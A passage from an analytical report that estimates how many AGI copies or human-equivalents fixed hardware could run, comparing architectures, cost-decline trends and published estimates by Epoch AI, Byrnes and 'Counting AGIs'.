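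For a company that keeps the same million H100s, 3-fold per year is the most suitable rate in the table, because it covers inference and excludes savings from cheaper chips and, as far as possible, from shrinking profit margins. At that rate, the company could run about 1,100 copies after three years and 40,000 after a little over six. A customer who rents computing power would reach the $50 budget sooner, because chips would also get cheaper.

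The cost could fall faster than the trend in the first months. If tuning the software gave the 20-fold speedup that Byrnes thinks possible, only a 50-fold reduction would remain, which would take 3.6 years at 3-fold per year. The AGI might also speed up the work, but 40 copies would add little to a research staff of thousands. Cheaper AI systems that were not quite AGI could contribute more at that stage.

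Costs could also stop falling before they reach the budget. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model cannot have strong general abilities, however well it is trained. If the budget required a model smaller than that, the developer would need cheaper hardware or a different architecture.

### Trends do not carry over to a new paradigm

Every rate in the table comes from language models. An AGI that worked differently could start at a different cost, and that cost could fall at a different rate. Many of the savings depend on particular features of language models. An AGI without a key-value cache could not benefit from cache compression, and one that did not reason in tokens could not save computation by writing fewer of them. Lower-precision arithmetic might carry over, and so might distillation if a small network could learn from the large one.

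The compute needed to train image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, has fallen at rates similar to those for language models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites one estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed standard fell 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold per year, and another that it halved every nine months, or about 2.5-fold per year. Both kinds of model are deep neural networks trained on the same kinds of chips, so their similar rates are only weak evidence about an AGI that has less in common with them.

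The research needed for a given saving also differs between fields. Tadepalli lists published estimates of how many times efficiency doubled each time total research effort doubled. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. At these rates, making a system 1,000 times cheaper to run would require total research effort to grow about 4,100-fold in a field like chess, 240-fold in one like vision and 39-fold in one like language models. The last three figures are this report's own calculations, and they assume that each rate would hold over the whole range and apply to inference.

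A new field could still make fast progress because it starts with little research behind it. If ten person-years of work had produced the first brain-like AGI, 4,100 times as much would be 41,000 person-years, or about four years of work for 10,000 researchers. At the rate for language models, the total would be 390 person-years, which 1,000 researchers could do in less than five months. However, a first version that already ran about as efficiently as a brain might leave no room for a 1,000-fold saving.

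## One stock of hardware, several architectures

The estimates so far differ in hardware as well as architecture, so this section isolates the effect of architecture by holding the hardware fixed at the chips OpenAI used to run its models in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these chips were equivalent to 480,000 H100s and could do about 10^25 useful FLOP per day, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is about 12% of their rated speed.

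The next table divides this hardware among copies of several kinds of system. All the counts are this report's own calculations. The third column gives the number of copies that could work around the clock at human speed. The last column gives the number of people working eight-hour days who would do the same work, which is three times the number of copies.

| Architecture | Cost of one copy at human speed | Copies working around the clock | Human-equivalents |
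|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that needs as many tokens as human thought | 8.3 tokens/s | 26 million | 80 million |
| Language model at GPT-5's rate on METR's software tasks | 28 to 280 tokens/s | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain-like AGI, Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 FLOP/s | 1.2 million | 3.5 million |
| Private weights, one chip per copy | 1 H100 | 480,000 | 1.4 million |
| Brain, Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 FLOP/s | 116,000 | 350,000 |
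| Private weights, eight chips per copy | 8 H100s | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Emulation of individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 FLOP/s | 116 | 350 |

The rows for language models start from 19 trillion tokens per day, a figure based partly on how much people used ChatGPT. If the chips did 10^25 FLOP to generate those tokens, GPT-5 would have about 260 billion active parameters, near the top of Epoch AI's range. With 50 billion active parameters, the same chips could generate 100 trillion tokens per day, and the figures in both rows would be about five times higher.

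The rows for private weights assume that each copy works at human speed. A 70-billion-parameter model on its own H100 can write up to 48 tokens per second, within the range GPT-5 needs to match a person's speed on METR's tasks. If the 70-billion-parameter model needed no more tokens than human thought, each copy would work almost six times as fast as a person, and the 480,000 copies would do the work of about 8 million people.

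### Epoch AI's comparison with the brain

Epoch AI also divides OpenAI's hardware by 10^15 FLOP/s. It gets about 100,000 workers and calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. On the article's rounded figures, the gap between 7 million workers and 100,000 is only 70-fold. (Using the 80 million workers from human thinking speed would make it 800-fold, so that does not explain the 500 either.)

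The two numbers are also based on different working hours, eight a day for the 7 million people and 24 for the 100,000 brains. After correcting for this and for rounding, the 100,000 brains are equivalent to 350,000 people working eight hours a day, which is one-twentieth of the 7 million.

The remaining difference is in the amount of computation assumed per copy. Epoch AI's median implies that GPT-5 uses about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s to do one person's work at human speed, a twentieth of 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI describes both methods as highly uncertain, partly because nobody knows precisely how much computation the brain does.

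### Why brain-like AGI does not give more copies

Byrnes expects AGI to need far less computing power than most forecasters expect. At his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s, OpenAI's chips would run brain-like AGIs equivalent to 3.5 million people. That is half of Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5, because 10^14 FLOP/s is about twice the computing power that the median implies for GPT-5. Byrnes's figure is low compared with other estimates for the brain, but today's language models already need little computing power for the tasks they can do.

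His much larger populations come partly from counting more hardware. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, 33 times as many as in the table. Running them at their full rated speed instead of 12% of it multiplies the population by about eight again. Together, these changes raise the population from 1.2 million copies to 320 million, which matches his "hundreds of millions".

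Gaming cards would have added little to that total at first. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* mentions that about 130,000 RTX 4090s had apparently been sold by January 2023. At full rated speed, those cards could run about 108,000 copies.

The architectures also differ in what each copy can do. GPT-5's human-equivalents can be counted only for tasks that GPT-5 can already perform. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes contrasts three views of how AI might take on a new job, such as industrial design. Economists tend to expect people to do the research and development needed to adapt the AI, while researchers who focus on language models expect other AIs to do that work eventually. Byrnes thinks a copy of a brain-like AGI could learn the job by itself, as a person can, so nobody would need to adapt it. If he is right, a developer could move its 1.2 million copies of a brain-like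 AGI to any kind of cognitive work, whereas the count for GPT-5 would vary by task and be zero for some.

Byrnes's cost estimate is for an AGI that can do science as well as John von Neumann. He points out that in early 2023, eight connected A100s, the generation of chips before the H100, already rented for less than $10 per hour. He thinks that even if his estimate were ten times too low, being able to create any number of von Neumanns at that price would transform the world. At eight chips per copy, OpenAI's 2025 hardware would run 60,000 copies.

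However, a developer might not want to run as many copies as possible. Byrnes accepts that larger AGIs will almost certainly be more capable than smaller ones, so the developer could use the same chips to run fewer copies, each more capable than any person. The number of copies would then be a poor measure of how much they could do.

### Which terms move the count most

The next table ranks the main terms in the division by how much the count changes when each goes from its low value to its high value. The values come from the estimates in earlier sections, except in the last row, which uses Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total stock of chips in 2025.

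| Term | Values compared | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per copy, if AGI is not a language model | 10^14 or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10,000-fold |
| Sharing of weights, for a dense 70-billion-parameter model | Shared or private | 5-fold to 300-fold |
| Length of prompts, for a language model | 8,000 or 128,000 tokens | 40-fold |
| Tokens that replace a workday | 240,000 or 8 million | 33-fold |
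| Whose chips count | OpenAI's inference chips or all running chips | 33-fold |
| Active parameters in GPT-5 | 50 or 300 billion | 6-fold |
| Utilization, for a language model | 5% or 30% | 6-fold |
| Hours in a working day | 8 or 24 | 3-fold |
| OpenAI's total stock | 0.8 or 1.4 million H100-equivalents | less than 2-fold |

The factors are uncertain in different ways. Working hours are a convention, and the choice of whose chips to count depends on the question. Forecasters could learn the number of active parameters if OpenAI published it. The first two rows depend on an invention that nobody has made.

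Multiplying the ranges of all these factors would give too wide an overall range, because the terms would rarely all be at their extremes at once, even if they were independent. Multiplying the ranges for tokens per workday, active parameters and utilization gives a 1,200-fold spread, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5, from 400,000 to about 300 million workers, spans a factor of 750.

### The terms depend on one another

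An architecture that needs less computing power per copy may also arrive earlier, when there is less hardware to run it on. Suppose one design needs a tenth as much computing power per copy as another and reaches AGI two years sooner. OpenAI's fleet has been growing about fourfold per year, so two years earlier it would be a sixteenth as large. The more efficient design would then start with only about 60% as many copies as the other would start with two years later. The two starting populations would be equal if the more efficient design arrived about 20 months earlier. On any given date after both exist, the same hardware could still run ten times as many copies of the more efficient design.

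Sam Altman argued in 2023 that short timelines to AGI would make a slower takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning fewer chips waiting to run the new software. Byrnes replies that if his own estimates are right, the overhang is already so large that this argument is very weak. At 12% utilization, the world's running chips at the end of 2025 could have supported nearly 40 million copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each. The population would still depend on when AGI arrived, since the world's stock of chips had roughly tripled in a year.

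Utilization also depends on the architecture. The 12% in the first table is for chips that serve language models. In a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Cannell accepts 10^14 as the better median for the number of signals the brain's synapses handle each second, but he considers the arithmetic too sparse for GPUs to do efficiently. If a brain-like copy needed 30 H100s for that reason, OpenAI's chips would support 16,000 copies instead of 1.2 million. If the chips could run it at their full rated speed, they would support 9.6 million. Memory could be a separate limit, since only 384,000 copies would fit if each took 100 GB.

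Architecture also affects which owners can use their chips efficiently. A large operator can fill the batches that make shared weights cheap to serve, but a person with one chip and one task cannot. A commenter on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* suggests that whether chip designers can cheaply remove the memory bottleneck might determine how far a few companies dominate AI deployment. Private weights would remove most of the large operator's advantage, because copies could no longer share each read of the weights from memory. Each chip would run fewer copies, but scattered chips would become more useful.

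A copy might also need private weights to learn a profession. In that case, the comparison with shared weights would be misleading, because the copies with shared weights, though more numerous, could not do the same work. Epoch AI suggests that millions of digital workers could gain missing skills very quickly by pooling what they learn on the job. Such pooling would be harder for copies with private weights.

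### Averaging unlike methods

Stewart Hunter and Taylor conclude in *Counting AGIs* that the initial AGI population will probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human-equivalents, and most of their methods point towards the higher end. They compare the low end to adding a mid-sized city's professionals to the economy.

They also average every estimate they print for Methods 1 to 4, across all the years they consider, giving each equal weight. The average is 2.8 billion AGIs, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest estimates.

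The first average is well above the top of their own range because a few very large numbers dominate it. Five of the printed estimates account for about 95% of the total. All five are for 2030 or later and come from Method 2, which uses a flat cost per token. Weighting every estimate equally also gives more influence to methods that fill more rows. Method 4 appears eight times because it combines four human word rates with two assumptions about chips. Adding a fifth word rate would change the overall average without adding any information about AGI.

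Choosing a single year does not solve the problem. For 2030, using Davidson's 10 words per second where a method needs a human rate, the four methods give:

- Method 1: 7,800 copies
- Method 2: 6.1 billion
- Method 3: 22 million
- Method 4: 20 million

The four methods' estimates have a mean of 1.5 billion, a median of 21 million and a geometric mean, which suits numbers that differ by large factors, of 12 million. None of these averages resolves the disagreement between the methods. Method 1 assumes that all the growth in training compute goes into larger models, while Method 2 assumes that none of it makes tokens more expensive, so they can't both be right. Someone who thought the four methods equally likely to be right could use 1.5 billion as an expected value, but none of the methods gives a population near that size.

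Stewart Hunter and Taylor then suggest three multipliers: 3 because AGIs don't sleep, 4 for several AGI projects, and 2 for moving training chips to inference. Together, these raise the averages to 67 billion (about eight times the number of people alive) and 1.5 billion. The factor of 3 is reasonable if the result is a number of human-equivalents. But the factor of 2 counts every chip twice in Method 4, which already uses all of a company's chips to run copies.

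Multiplying one company's hardware by 4 can also give a total larger than the world's supply. Method 4 gives one company 102 million H100-equivalents in 2030, so four such companies would need 408 million. If spending on AI chips stayed flat after 2026, the whole world would have only about 320 million by the end of 2030. If spending grew by 30% per year, the four companies would need nearly two thirds of the world's stock.

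*Counting AGIs*, a four-week course project by Stewart Hunter and Taylor, recommends picking a year of interest and examining the estimates for that year instead of relying on the overall average. The reader still has to choose between the methods, because each assumes a different cost per copy.
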